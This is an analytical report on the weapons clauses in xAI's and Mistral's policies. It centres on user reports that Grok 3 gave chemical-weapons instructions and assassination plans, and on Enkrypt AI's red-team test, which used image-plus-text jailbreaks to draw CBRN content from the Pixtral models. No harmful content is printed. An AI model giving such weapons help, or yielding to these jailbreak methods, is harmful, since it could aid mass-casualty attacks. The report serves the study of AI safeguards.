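# Weapons clauses at xAI and Mistral after reports of chemical and biological outputs

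## What is a weapons clause, and what else stands between a user and a dangerous answer?

A weapons clause is the part of an AI company's terms that forbids people to use its models for weapons-related work. It normally sits in the acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do. In February 2025 a user reported that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had given him detailed chemical-weapons instructions. In May the security company Enkrypt AI reported that the Pixtral models of the French company Mistral gave out far more chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content than rival models did. Both companies had already forbidden weapons-related use, Mistral by the spring of 2024 and xAI by January 2025. A company can forbid a use and still ship a model that helps with it, because the terms have no direct effect on what the model writes.

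xAI dates from 2023 and makes the Grok chatbot. Its name needs a word of explanation, because it changed twice in 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February, and on 6 July the company began to call itself SpaceXAI, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk announced a further change, to SpaceXSI, in which SI stands for super intelligence. He was following President Trump's push to drop the term "artificial intelligence", according to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026). The contracting party in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms of 27 October, is now SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. What follows keeps to "xAI" at every date.

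The SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy (2026) has an effective date of 14 August, seven weeks before Musk announced the name in its title. The company presumably changed the name later without updating the date, so anyone comparing versions of these documents cannot assume that all the text on a page is as old as its effective date.

### A contract with the user

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman describes an acceptable use policy as a developer's rules on how people can and cannot use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. Developers bind users to these rules by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence.

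Anyone who breaks xAI's policy risks action against their account, up to suspension or termination. Under its consumer terms, xAI can cut off a user without notice and at its sole discretion, and a user who thinks this was a mistake can appeal by email. Under Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025), violators also risk temporary suspension or permanent termination, as well as a report to the authorities where appropriate.

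None of this changes the model. An account ban comes after the answer, and only if the company notices. Someone planning a mass killing also seems unlikely to worry about a closed account. Klyman argues more mildly that companies using AI models tend to obey these policies for fear of legal trouble, but that they are unlikely to change the average individual's behavior much. He also argues that the policies serve to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user. xAI's consumer terms do this by making users responsible for what Grok produces at their request and requiring them to cover xAI's losses from claims arising from their use.

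A written rule gives a company grounds to ban someone, and it can also give its engineers a target. Klyman cites OpenAI, which reported removing some material that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data and then training the model to refuse certain instructions. The policy shaped the model in that case, but only because people at the company did that separate work.

### The measures that act on the answer

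That separate work includes refusal training, which xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the February 2025 first version of its risk management framework, describes as training Grok to decline harmful requests. The draft also describes input and output filters, which are classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check what the user typed or what the model wrote when the subject is weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. xAI (2026), the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, also lists system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer to the model that take priority over the user's.

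Only some of these measures stay with a model when it leaves the developer's servers. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes it, although people who have the parameters can often train it away. A system prompt is text that the developer supplies with each conversation, and a filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model. Someone who downloads the model and runs it at home gets neither unless they set them up.

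Klyman uses "model behaviour policy" to mean a developer's decisions about what the model should do, and he distinguishes it from the acceptable use policy, which covers what users may do. The two can differ. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to produce rude text.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended and out-of-scope uses. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so an "out-of-scope" use carries less weight than a prohibited one. A risk management framework is a developer's account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It commits the developer, at least on paper, but places no duty on the user. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December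 2025, including xAI but not Mistral.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. He breaks the weapons clause by sending the message, whether or not the chatbot helps. If the model's training does not lead it to decline and no filter blocks the exchange, he gets his answer. A nursing student who asks the same chatbot how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning has not broken the clause, but a crude filter that reacts to the name of the poison may block her question.

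One difficulty is that the clause concerns what a person is doing, which the model can infer only from the text it receives. In its August framework, xAI (2025) described its most basic safeguard as training and instructing its models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm, but people with bad intent do not always show it.

Recent test figures give an idea of how often both kinds of error happen. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier*, which xAI published on 1 September 2026, reports results from LatchBio, an outside evaluator. LatchBio mixed routine biological tasks with 46 red-team tasks, which disguised hazardous requests as ordinary research to draw harmful help out of the model. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI adds that no other model in the test scored above 50% on both. Even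 the model with the best balance therefore failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks, though it did not necessarily give useful help on those, and some of its failures on routine tasks may reflect a lack of skill rather than refusals. xAI writes that it regards the risk from excessive refusals as equal to the risk of aiding malicious use, since refusing to help biologists also slows the detection of outbreaks. Not everyone will accept that the two risks are equal, but a developer has to trade one against the other, and does so through training and filter settings rather than the wording of the weapons clause.

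### CBRN and uplift

CBRN is the usual shorthand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and it is used for weapons, materials and information. AI developers single out this category because one successful attack could do very great harm. They ask how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much it helps a person beyond the help they could get without it.

Uplift is a comparison, which is the main reason for treating textbook facts and step-by-step help differently. Any pharmacology textbook covers how a nerve agent acts on the body, so a model that repeats the explanation adds almost nothing. A model that guides someone through a particular procedure can do more than a book, because it can adapt to the person's situation and respond when an attempt fails. xAI builds its safeguards around this idea. Its stated strategy is to identify the critical steps in the major risk scenarios,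 which it calls bottlenecks, and to put several layers of safeguards at those steps. The reasoning is that most people who might want such a weapon would get stuck somewhere, and that a model does the most damage by helping them past that point.

One danger xAI names is that models could automate the compilation of knowledge. Public facts that are harmless one by one may still amount to uplift once a model has gathered and ordered them, so "it's all on the internet" is a weak defence. But a long and alarming answer may also contain errors, or offer nothing that a library does not. Measuring uplift requires comparing what people manage with the model and without it, and xAI lists such human uplift studies among the evaluation methods it may use. One user's account of a frightening answer or a tester's count of harmful answers doesn't provide that comparison.

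Weapons clauses apply whether or not the information is public. xAI forbids using its service to develop chemical or biological weapons, and a person who does so violates its terms even if every answer they received was in an encyclopedia.

### Klyman's survey of 2024

Klyman reviewed the policies of 30 developers in the spring of 2024 and found that only a minority explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. The first version of his *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published that April, listed six that did: the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. The fuller paper later that year added Amazon as a seventh. By comparison, 26 of the 30 explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation. Klyman suspected that some developers were responding more to political and reputational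 risk than to any assessment of harm.

He went through each policy line by line, listed 127 kinds of prohibited use, and counted a developer as prohibiting one only where its wording was nearly identical to the category. A developer's absence from the six or seven does not mean it permitted weapons work. All 30 prohibited content that breaks the law, which would cover much of that work.

Klyman found 38 separate prohibitions in Mistral's terms, the third-longest list among the developers that released their main models' weights. One of his explanations for such long lists is that developers who publish weights often cannot enforce their rules against individuals, so they lose little by adding another.

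xAI was not in the sample of 30. It appears in a separate list of models that came with no acceptable use policy, on account of Grok-1, whose weights it had released under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence without restrictions on use. That does not show that xAI had no rules for its chatbot at the time, because Mistral is on the same list for its Mixtral-8x7B model while also being one of the 30. The survey is simply silent on xAI's weapons clause.

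Evidence on enforcement was thin. Of the ten leading developers that Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they did so. In a later round of transparency reports, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level details about enforcement. Google disclosed in that round that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

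Anthropic, one of the original six, has since rewritten its weapons clause, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The old clause covered weapons and dangerous materials in general, while the new one names high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons.

### How people reach the models

Klyman also observed that enforcement depends heavily on how users reach a model. A developer that serves a model through its own API (the interface other software uses to call the model) can moderate it much as a social media company moderates posts, but strict enforcement is close to impossible when people run the model on their own machines.

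Grok is available through at least four channels. People use it in xAI's app and on its website under the consumer terms, while developers and businesses use the API under separate enterprise terms. xAI's acceptable use policy applies to both groups. Many people also use Grok on the social network X, where they accept X's terms of service instead of xAI's consumer terms, so it is unclear from xAI's documents alone which weapons clause covers a question asked there. The fourth channel is downloads, such as the Grok-1 weights that Klyman listed.

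Mistral is a Paris-based company that Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in 2023, and it offers both open-weight and proprietary models, according to *Mistral AI rebaptise « Le Chat » en « Vibe »*.

Mistral's assistant was called Le Chat until 28 May 2026, when the company relaunched it as Vibe (*Vibe gets to work*, 2026). Vibe runs on the web, on phones and in programmers' tools, and *Le Chat is now Vibe* tells users that their accounts and conversations carry over. Developers reach the models through the API on Mistral's Studio platform. Partner clouds, including Amazon Web Services, also offer them. Some customers run the models on their own infrastructure, and anyone can download the open-weight ones.

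Mistral's Usage Policy applies only to products on Mistral's own platform and applications. It expressly excludes products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, as well as Mistral's open-source models. The same model can therefore be covered by Mistral's weapons clause or not, depending on where a person gets it.

Mistral presents that freedom as a selling point. When it announced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it opened a preview through the API and promised the weights by the end of the month. It argued that refusals by a provider can block legitimate work, and that organisations should be able to run the model under their own policies. The argument concerned cybersecurity, where defenders often have to reproduce an attack to prove that a flaw is real. It does not carry over easily to chemical or biological weapons, but open weights give users the same freedom on every subject.

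Large customers may also have their own arrangements. Klyman pointed out in 2024 that developers could negotiate private contracts with weapons manufacturers regardless of what their public policies prohibited. Mistral prohibits military and warfare uses, yet defence customers bring in 10 to 15 percent of its revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business."

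## What did Grok 3 produce in February 2025, and how well was it established?

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025: Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*, wrote on the 18th that the release had come "last night". People could use the model on X, on Grok's website and in the iPhone app. Developers had no API access yet, and xAI had not published the weights, so in the days that followed the company controlled every deployment channel. The release also brought DeepSearch, a feature that searches the web and writes up what it finds, according to Slashdot's *xAI Releases Its Latest Flagship Model, Grok 3*.

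Outsiders knew very little about how xAI had tested the model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, complained that there was still no model card and that on safety "we are totally in the dark". The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, suspected from how freely the model answered that xAI had skipped the weeks or months of red teaming that other labs do before a launch. xAI already had a clause forbidding weapons-related use, and in its *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 February, it promised "heightened safeguards" for requests such as step-by-step instructions for mass violence.

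### The posts of 22 to 24 February

On 22 February, before Linus Ekenstam complained, an X user who posts as ClarkMcDo wrote that Grok had explained how to make and sell illegal drugs, then moved on to chemical weapons, including one it had supposedly invented. He was angry that the Grok team had not answered his messages, and said he would make the matter trend until they noticed.

Ekenstam's posts about chemical weapons followed on about 23 February. He wrote that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons of mass destruction, with a full list of suppliers and guidance on getting the materials. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also mentioned step-by-step guides and quoted him as saying that the compound could kill millions of people. On 24 February, according to dated posts in The Daily Dot (2025), he added that Grok had produced several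 plans to assassinate Musk and other well-known people.

He also said in a video that he and about nine other people had been trying to get the xAI team to take some things down or "just turn it off", at least for a while. He said he did not care how truth-seeking the model was meant to be, because the material was dangerous.

### What Ekenstam showed

Ekenstam is a co-founder of Flocurve, which makes software for finding sales leads, and he calls himself an "AI evangelist". Nothing in the coverage suggests that he has any training in chemistry. He doesn't seem to be a habitual opponent of AI, and if he had only wanted attention, he would have had less reason to spend time trying to reach the company. He was probably sincerely alarmed by something he saw, but he probably couldn't judge how good it was.

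In *Elon’s Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…*, an informal blog post, Werner says he redacted his screenshot and did not name the substance. This was responsible, because posting the full text would have spread the information he was warning about, but readers had to take his word for the length of the material, the supplier list and the quality of the instructions.

He could have given the text privately to a chemist or an arms-control body, who could have reported on its quality without repeating it. Neither VentureBeat nor the Daily Dot mentioned anyone doing so. The British radio station LBC did ask specialists to assess Grok's answers when it ran its own test in January 2026, as Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*.

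The claim that Grok 3 wrote something long about making a chemical weapon is plausible. ClarkMcDo had described something very similar a day earlier. Other users reported getting instructions for incendiary weapons and 3D-printed firearms, and in January some had complained that Grok gave instructions for homemade explosives. Tangermann reported in Futurism that, in the week of Grok 3's release, the security company Adversa AI had found it extremely vulnerable to simple jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful content. Mowshowitz, who was using Grok as his default model at the time, thought it would tell people how to do almost anything with the slightest prompting.

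None of these people strictly reproduced Ekenstam's result, which would have required putting the same request to the same model and comparing the answers. ClarkMcDo came closest, and he linked to a chat, which is better evidence than a screenshot. But the passage that The Daily Dot's *'Turn it off'* quoted from the chat was about drugs, and the reporter relied on ClarkMcDo's description for the chemical weapons.

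Neither VentureBeat nor the Daily Dot reported whether Ekenstam asked plainly or used a jailbreak. If he needed a jailbreak, Grok 3 had a safeguard that could be bypassed, as was common in chatbots of the period, but if a plain question was enough, it had no working safeguard on the subject. Mowshowitz's review suggests that this difference mattered less than usual for Grok 3, because the jailbreaks he saw took almost no effort.

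### Whether the instructions were any good

Mowshowitz wrote that Grok would tell people anything, "assuming it knows how", but most of the press left out that qualification. Nobody publicly checked whether Grok knew how to make a chemical weapon.

The length of the answer is poor evidence of its accuracy. After a week of use, Mowshowitz judged that much of the text in Grok's long answers was "slop", though well organised and easy to navigate. A reader without the relevant training can easily mistake good organisation for accuracy. He also described an error that was hard to detect from the answer alone. A user had asked Grok to check the truth of Musk's last 1,000 posts and received a confident verdict. Mowshowitz checked Grok's log and found that it had not opened anything on X and had drawn on unrelated articles.

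The same caution applies to the weapon that Grok supposedly invented for ClarkMcDo. Language models readily make up names and properties, so a new name is not evidence of a new substance, let alone one that works.

The supplier list is harder to dismiss, because chemical companies are easy to find and a model with web search could well assemble an accurate list of them. It is unclear from the coverage whether Ekenstam used DeepSearch. If he did, the list probably came from live web pages; otherwise, Grok may have produced some of it from memory and got it wrong. Even with an accurate list, a buyer could be refused, since many sellers check who is buying and why. Even if the compound could kill millions, that does not show that the instructions for making it were right.

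So the reports did not establish uplift, and some X users dismissed the matter for that reason. Mowshowitz describes people who replied that the information was going to spread anyway, and others who were pleased that xAI was handing it out. Both the alarm and the argument that the information would spread anyway depend on whether Grok's text added anything to the public material, which neither side could know without an expert reading.

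The uncertainty doesn't excuse xAI much, because a model that writes hundreds of pages of instructions for a chemical weapon has failed to refuse, whether or not the instructions are good. If its safeguards failed only on worthless answers, xAI was lucky. Ekenstam's reports and the others from that week are fairly good evidence that xAI released Grok 3 without effective refusals on weapons. They are much weaker evidence for his larger claim that it had given him the means to kill on a mass scale.

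### How the press told it

News outlets stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. VentureBeat wrote that Ekenstam "alleged" he had received the instructions, but near the end of the same article treated Grok's ability to provide hazardous information as settled. The Daily Dot's headline used the phrase "chemical weapons recipes" without a qualifier.

French-language sites picked the story up several days later. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news reports, lists eight articles in its entry on Grok 3. Four of them, all in French and published between 28 February and 4 March, concern the chemical weapons. Trust My Science wrote in its headline that Grok 3 was "accused" of revealing instructions, while Developpez.com stated as fact that it provided hundreds of pages of them, with the full list of suppliers. Judging by these headlines and the monitor's summaries,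 the articles repeated Ekenstam's account and added no new tests.

The monitor's own text goes further. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* includes an AI-generated summary in which Grok 3 alarms "testers", in the plural. The reasons attached to the articles classify the case as an incident, meaning that harm has happened, and not merely as a hazard. They treat the spread of dangerous instructions as a harm in itself and name no one injured by a weapon. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view, but anyone who counts AI incidents from such databases will still count this one as realised harm, based on a few social media posts.

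### xAI's response

xAI does not appear to have made any public statement about the chemical-weapons reports. The only current xAI employee whom VentureBeat quoted was Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, and he was addressing the week's other row, in which he blamed a recent hire from OpenAI for a system-prompt line telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

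Most of what is known about the fix comes from Ekenstam. He later wrote that xAI had responded by adding safeguards and that some could still be worked around, but that "initially triggers now seem to be working". In Werner's retelling, the company was very responsive and it became much harder to get the information out of Grok. Mowshowitz gives some independent support. He observed an ongoing effort to patch at least some of the holes and credited xAI with being responsive in some cases, though he expected the patches only to add friction.

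Ekenstam's report is better evidence than it may seem, because he had no obvious reason to flatter xAI. He had called for the model to be switched off, but now reported an improvement and acknowledged that it was incomplete. However, he was one person testing by hand, and he published no before-and-after comparison. He did not specify how much still got through or whether it included the worst of the original material.

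xAI acted quickly. VentureBeat probably published its article on 24 February or slightly earlier, since it dated the screenshots of the disputed system prompt to the previous day and Nolan was already covering that dispute in Fortune early on the 24th. If the article mentioned the new safeguards from the start, xAI acted within a day or so of Ekenstam's posts. It had certainly acted by 28 February, because the OECD's monitor refers to the company's "reactive measures" in its summary of an article from that day.

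In August 2025, xAI presented this approach as a strength, writing in its risk management framework that it identifies risks faster because it monitors the public's interaction with Grok on X and responds rapidly when risks appear. That fits the events of February, but it also means letting users find the problem first, which is how the Marketing AI Institute saw it at the time.

### Which layer did xAI change?

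No source identifies what xAI altered, so the rest is inference from the speed and the partial effect of the fix.

Changing the system prompt is the fastest option, since added lines take effect at once. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when Grok began producing odd political answers in May 2025, two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the system prompt is how one would change a chatbot's output very quickly and without regard for side effects. xAI was using the method in February. Mowshowitz found a line in Grok's system prompt on February 21 that had not been there the day before, written to stop one embarrassing question circulating on X. It worked on that question and little else, which resembles what Ekenstam noticed about the weapons fix.

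A filter is also plausible. Ekenstam's word "triggers" suggests a reaction to particular subjects or phrases, which is how a filter works, although an instruction in the system prompt could look the same from outside. A company that already has a filter running can tighten it within hours. xAI's February draft described such filters, but that does not prove they were running on Grok 3 that week.

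Further refusal training seems less likely as a first response. The developer has to collect examples, train the model on them and check that it hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks, which usually takes longer than a day or two. But Mowshowitz noted that xAI was releasing models while they were still in training, so a new version could have gone out within the week.

Outsiders could have partly worked out at the time how xAI made the fix. xAI made little effort to hide Grok's system prompt, and users were posting copies of it on X. Someone could have compared copies from before and after the fix. A new line about weapons would have suggested that xAI changed the prompt, while an unchanged prompt would have suggested a filter or training. VentureBeat and the Daily Dot published no such comparison.

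xAI could patch Grok 3, at whatever layer, only because the model was closed. With open weights, no patch would have reached the copies that people had already downloaded. Mowshowitz counted this in xAI's favour, since the developer of a closed model can patch it after release and, in a real emergency, withdraw it. The patch did not affect answers that people had already saved, and users had had the unpatched model for roughly a week. He hoped that nobody had used that time to do real damage.

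## What did Enkrypt AI's test of Mistral's Pixtral models show?

About ten weeks after Ekenstam's posts, Mistral faced a similar accusation, this time backed by figures. On 8 May 2025 Enkrypt AI published a test of two Mistral models, Pixtral-12B and Pixtral-Large (version 25.02), which take images and text and reply in text. According to its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025), 68% of harmful prompts drew unsafe content from them. Enkrypt AI also claimed that they were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN output than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 68% figure is mostly about a subject other than CBRN, and the 40-fold figure is based on a handful of answers. But the gap between the Mistral models and the other two is wide, and the test is much better evidence than a redacted screenshot.

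### How Enkrypt AI ran the test

Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral-12B on Mistral's own platform and Pixtral-Large on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Pixtral Large 25.02* (2025) dates the model's arrival there to 8 April, so the testing of Pixtral-Large presumably fell in the month before publication. The difference in platform matters because Mistral's terms treat the two channels differently, and because a cloud provider can add its own filters to a model. Enkrypt AI does not specify whether it left any optional filters or safety instructions on in either place, and its results describe the models as it accessed them that spring.

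Enkrypt AI used 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about CBRN weapons. It sorted the CBRN prompts into chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, but does not give the number in each. If it divided the prompts evenly, each subject had only 50. Enkrypt AI describes the prompts as realistic attempts to find information that could become dangerous if a model handled them badly.

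Enkrypt AI then turned every prompt into an image and a text designed to exploit the way these models combine the two. Because this tested the models under attack, the rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would get such answers. Enkrypt AI's press release, *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* (2025), attributes the failures to the images rather than to malicious text. The company did not publish a comparison with the same questions in plain text, which it would need to check this. The images may have bypassed the Pixtral models' refusals, or the models may have hardly ever refused questions on these subjects. Coverage of Grok 3 left a similar question open, since nobody reported whether Ekenstam had needed a jailbreak. A later Enkrypt AI study, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, by Birur, Baswa and colleagues (2025), separated direct requests from disguised ones and found a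 large difference between them.

People judged the answers, at least in part. Enkrypt AI calls its process "human-in-the-loop", which can mean anything from people reading every answer to people checking a program's verdicts. The evaluators considered each answer's quality and relevance and whether it broke policy. The company used their verdicts to calculate an attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. It does not identify the evaluators, mention whether any of them had training in chemistry or biology, or give a figure for how often two of them agreed. The threshold for a harmful answer was also fairly low, because the rate counts "sensitive or unsafe" answers, and much ordinary science is sensitive.

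### Which Claude model?

The Enkrypt AI report names the Anthropic model inconsistently. The name is "claude-3-sonnet" in the caption of the first chart and one of the summary points, but "claude-3.7-sonnet-latest" in two places in the running text and "claude-3.7-sonnet" in the passage on CBRN results. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the meaning of the ratio depends on which model was tested.

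The Claude model tested was almost certainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The press release repeats the caption's sentence nearly word for word but names "claude-3.7-sonnet", and so does a post that Enkrypt AI's chief technology officer wrote later that month. The longer name in the running text also has the form that developers use to call a model through an API, which suggests that someone copied it from the test setup. The caption also misnames GPT-4o as "gpt-4.0", an error that the press release repeats even though it corrects the Claude name.

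### From the ratios back to the rates

Five of every seven prompts in the test were about child exploitation, so the overall success rate of 68% is a poor measure of how often the weapons prompts succeeded. If the CBRN prompts succeeded 90% of the time with both models, for example, the child-exploitation prompts would need to have succeeded about 59% of the time for an overall rate of 68%, assuming the company counted every prompt equally.

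The 90% figure comes from a single sentence late in the report, where Enkrypt AI writes that "the model" generated CBRN information for 90% of the attacks. Enkrypt AI tested two models and does not specify which one it means. The preceding sentence describes the test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, with no mention of radiological or nuclear questions. That description may be left over from another of the company's reports. If it is accurate, the 90% includes some answers about hacking.

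The text gives no rates for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only ratios, but the ratios limit how high those rates could be. A model cannot give harmful answers to more than 100% of the prompts, so if a Pixtral model gave them 40 times as often as a rival, the rival gave them to at most 2.5% of the prompts, or five out of 200. For a ratio of 18, the limit is about 5.6%, or 11 prompts. The comparison models therefore refused or gave harmless answers to at least 94% of the prompts.

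The two ratios are harder to reconcile. In the passage on CBRN results, Enkrypt AI reports that Pixtral-Large did 18 times worse than the comparison models, but in the summary it gives a figure of 40 times for the two Mistral models together. If the 90% rate belongs to Pixtral-Large, the comparison models answered 5% of the prompts, or ten out of 200. Pixtral-12B then cannot have been 40 times worse, because that would require a rate of 200%.

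If the 90% and the 40-times figure both describe Pixtral-12B, the comparison models answered 2.25% of CBRN prompts on average, and Pixtral-Large, at 18 times that rate, answered about 40%. This reading is more likely because all the published CBRN figures fit it, but it is a reconstruction, and Enkrypt AI never attributes the 40-times figure to Pixtral-12B alone. The figures would also roughly fit if 18 and 40 referred to different rivals, but the company names both rivals each time. Depending on the reading, Pixtral-Large's CBRN rate could be 90% or about 40%.

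The figure of 40 is also very unstable. The table holds a Pixtral model at 180 harmful answers to the 200 prompts, the 90% rate, and varies its rival's number.

| Harmful answers from the rival, out of 200 | Rival's rate | How many times worse the Pixtral model is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 60 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 45 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 18 |
| 11 | 5.5% | 16 |

No whole number of harmful answers in the table gives a ratio of exactly 40, but averaging two rivals that gave nine between them does. One more harmful answer would lower the ratio to 36, and one fewer would raise it to 45, so judging a single answer from Claude differently could have changed the company's headline figure. The gap between the two rates would hardly have changed, since 90% against 2% is a difference of 88 percentage points and 90% against 2.5% is 87.5.

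Chance also makes the ratio of 18 uncertain. If one treats the 200 prompts as a random sample of dangerous questions, which is generous, ten harmful answers are compatible with a true rate from about 2.4% to 9%. The ratio could then be as low as 10 or as high as about 37. Enkrypt AI published no such range. Reporting "roughly 90% against roughly 5%", if that was the result, would have been less striking than a multiple but more informative.

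### What a harmful rating measures

Enkrypt AI prints one sample exchange from the CBRN test, about a chemical warfare agent, and blacks out most of both models' answers. Each model agreed at once and wrote a few short paragraphs. Enkrypt AI was right to redact the answers, for the same reason Ekenstam was, but readers can again see only that the models complied, not whether the content was correct.

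The attack success rate in this test mostly measures how often the models answered instead of refusing. A refusal counts as safe, and an answer on the subject is likely to count as harmful even if it would mislead a chemist. An answer of a few short paragraphs could contain one valuable idea but is unlikely to contain a working procedure. Enkrypt AI describes many of the CBRN answers as highly detailed, and its evaluators did look at quality, but it published no separate count of answers that were accurate or that went beyond what a library would have. It also ran no human uplift study.

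As a result, a small model with little knowledge that answers everything will score far worse than a capable model that refuses 95% of the time, even though the few answers the capable model gives may be more useful to someone planning an attack. Pixtral-12B has about a tenth of the parameters of Pixtral-Large. If the reconstruction above is right, it also complied more often, so the worst score in the study went to the model that probably had the least knowledge.

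Mistral's safeguards look weak even if the evaluators were far too strict. If half of the harmful ratings for the Pixtral models were discounted, a rate of 90% would fall to 45% and one of 40% to 20%, and both would still be several times higher than anything the comparison models could have scored. Correcting for strictness would also lower the rates for GPT-4o and Claude. The study establishes fairly well that, in the spring of 2025, two Mistral models offered through commercial channels answered a large share of weapons-related requests that GPT-4o and Claude almost always refused under the same kind of attack. It doesn't establish that anybody could have built a weapon with the answers.

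It is also hard to tell from the study how unusual Mistral was. Both comparison models came from American companies that keep their weights private and spend heavily on refusal training. Results for a vision model from another developer that publishes weights, such as Meta or Alibaba, would have helped readers judge whether Mistral was careless or typical among such companies. The press release mentions that the red teaming covered "several multimodal models" and that the report focused on two popular ones from Mistral. Harshangi (2025), the chief technology officer, wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral". That may well be true, but the only other models with results in the report did very well.

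### The company's interest, and its advice

Enkrypt AI sells a platform that detects, removes and monitors risks in AI systems, mostly to businesses, so a finding that popular models are dangerous without extra protection is good for its sales. The report ends with the company's contact details. Enkrypt AI published the report itself, without review by a journal or conference. It kept the prompts private, which is sensible for this subject but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. In August 2026 the software company Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI to add model security to its platform.

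A commercial motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, and inventing a gap of this size would have been risky because Mistral could have run a similar test and published the result. The motive more plausibly influenced choices such as leading with "40x" instead of the rates and picking two rivals with strong refusals. The errors in the captions and the passage about cybersecurity suggest haste more than dishonesty.

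The report ends with advice that closely follows Enkrypt AI's own product lines. It recommends safety training for the model, continuous automated red teaming, filters that adjust to context, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and a "risk card" that lists a model's weaknesses for customers. Some of this is a standard checklist, and the stress tests it suggests as examples are for bias in consumer banking and toxicity in customer support.

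Enkrypt AI's most specific recommendation is to train the models for one pass on its red-teaming data with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the better one (here, presumably, the refusal). This would change the model itself and so protect every new copy, including those on Bedrock. But a model trained on the prompts that exposed it will do well on those prompts, so only new ones would show whether it had learned to refuse the subject or just the examples. The company also judged that the models might suit narrow applications as they stood, and advised anyone using them to add protections.

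Enkrypt AI's five recommendations all concern the model and the systems around it. The company does not ask Mistral to change its terms, which is reasonable because its testers had not found them unclear.

### The replies from Mistral and AWS

Mistral responded to the report's findings on child safety. In Davies's Euronews Next article, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, a Mistral spokesperson said that the company has "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", called red teaming for child-abuse material essential, and said that it was partnering on this with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children. The spokesperson added that Mistral would examine the results in detail. The quoted reply does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content, dispute the figures or promise a particular fix.

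Mistral and Thorn had worked together on child safety commitments the year before, but a Thorn spokesperson told Euronews Next that Thorn was not then working with Mistral on any red teaming and that the two were in discussions. The one concrete measure in Mistral's reply was therefore apparently still under negotiation, and it would not have covered weapons.

The coverage probably explains part of the emphasis in Mistral's reply. Davies put the child-exploitation finding in the headline and gave the CBRN ratio one sentence, which mentioned neither the rivals used for comparison nor the adversarial prompts, although she explained the method in general terms further down. She may have asked the spokesperson few questions about weapons. But the CBRN claim was prominent in the press release, and Mistral had the chance to address it.

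The only press account of AWS's response is a line in ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*, which paraphrases AWS, the host of one of the models, as emphasising collaboration on safety measures to protect users. The article reads like a pitch to journalists (it includes the phrase "we think your readers will want to know"), so the paraphrase may be Enkrypt AI's rather than a reporter's. It does not mention AWS checking the results, adding filters to Pixtral-Large or considering withdrawing it from Bedrock.

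## Did xAI change its weapons clause?

xAI did not change the clause between the two versions of its policy on either side of the Grok 3 episode. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025, seven weeks before Ekenstam's posts about chemical weapons. It forbids people to use the service or its outputs to "Develop bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August 2026, contains the same nine words. The policy roughly doubled in length between those dates, but the additions are mostly about other matters, such as copying xAI's models, fraud and sexual images of real people.

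### An old list inside a new policy

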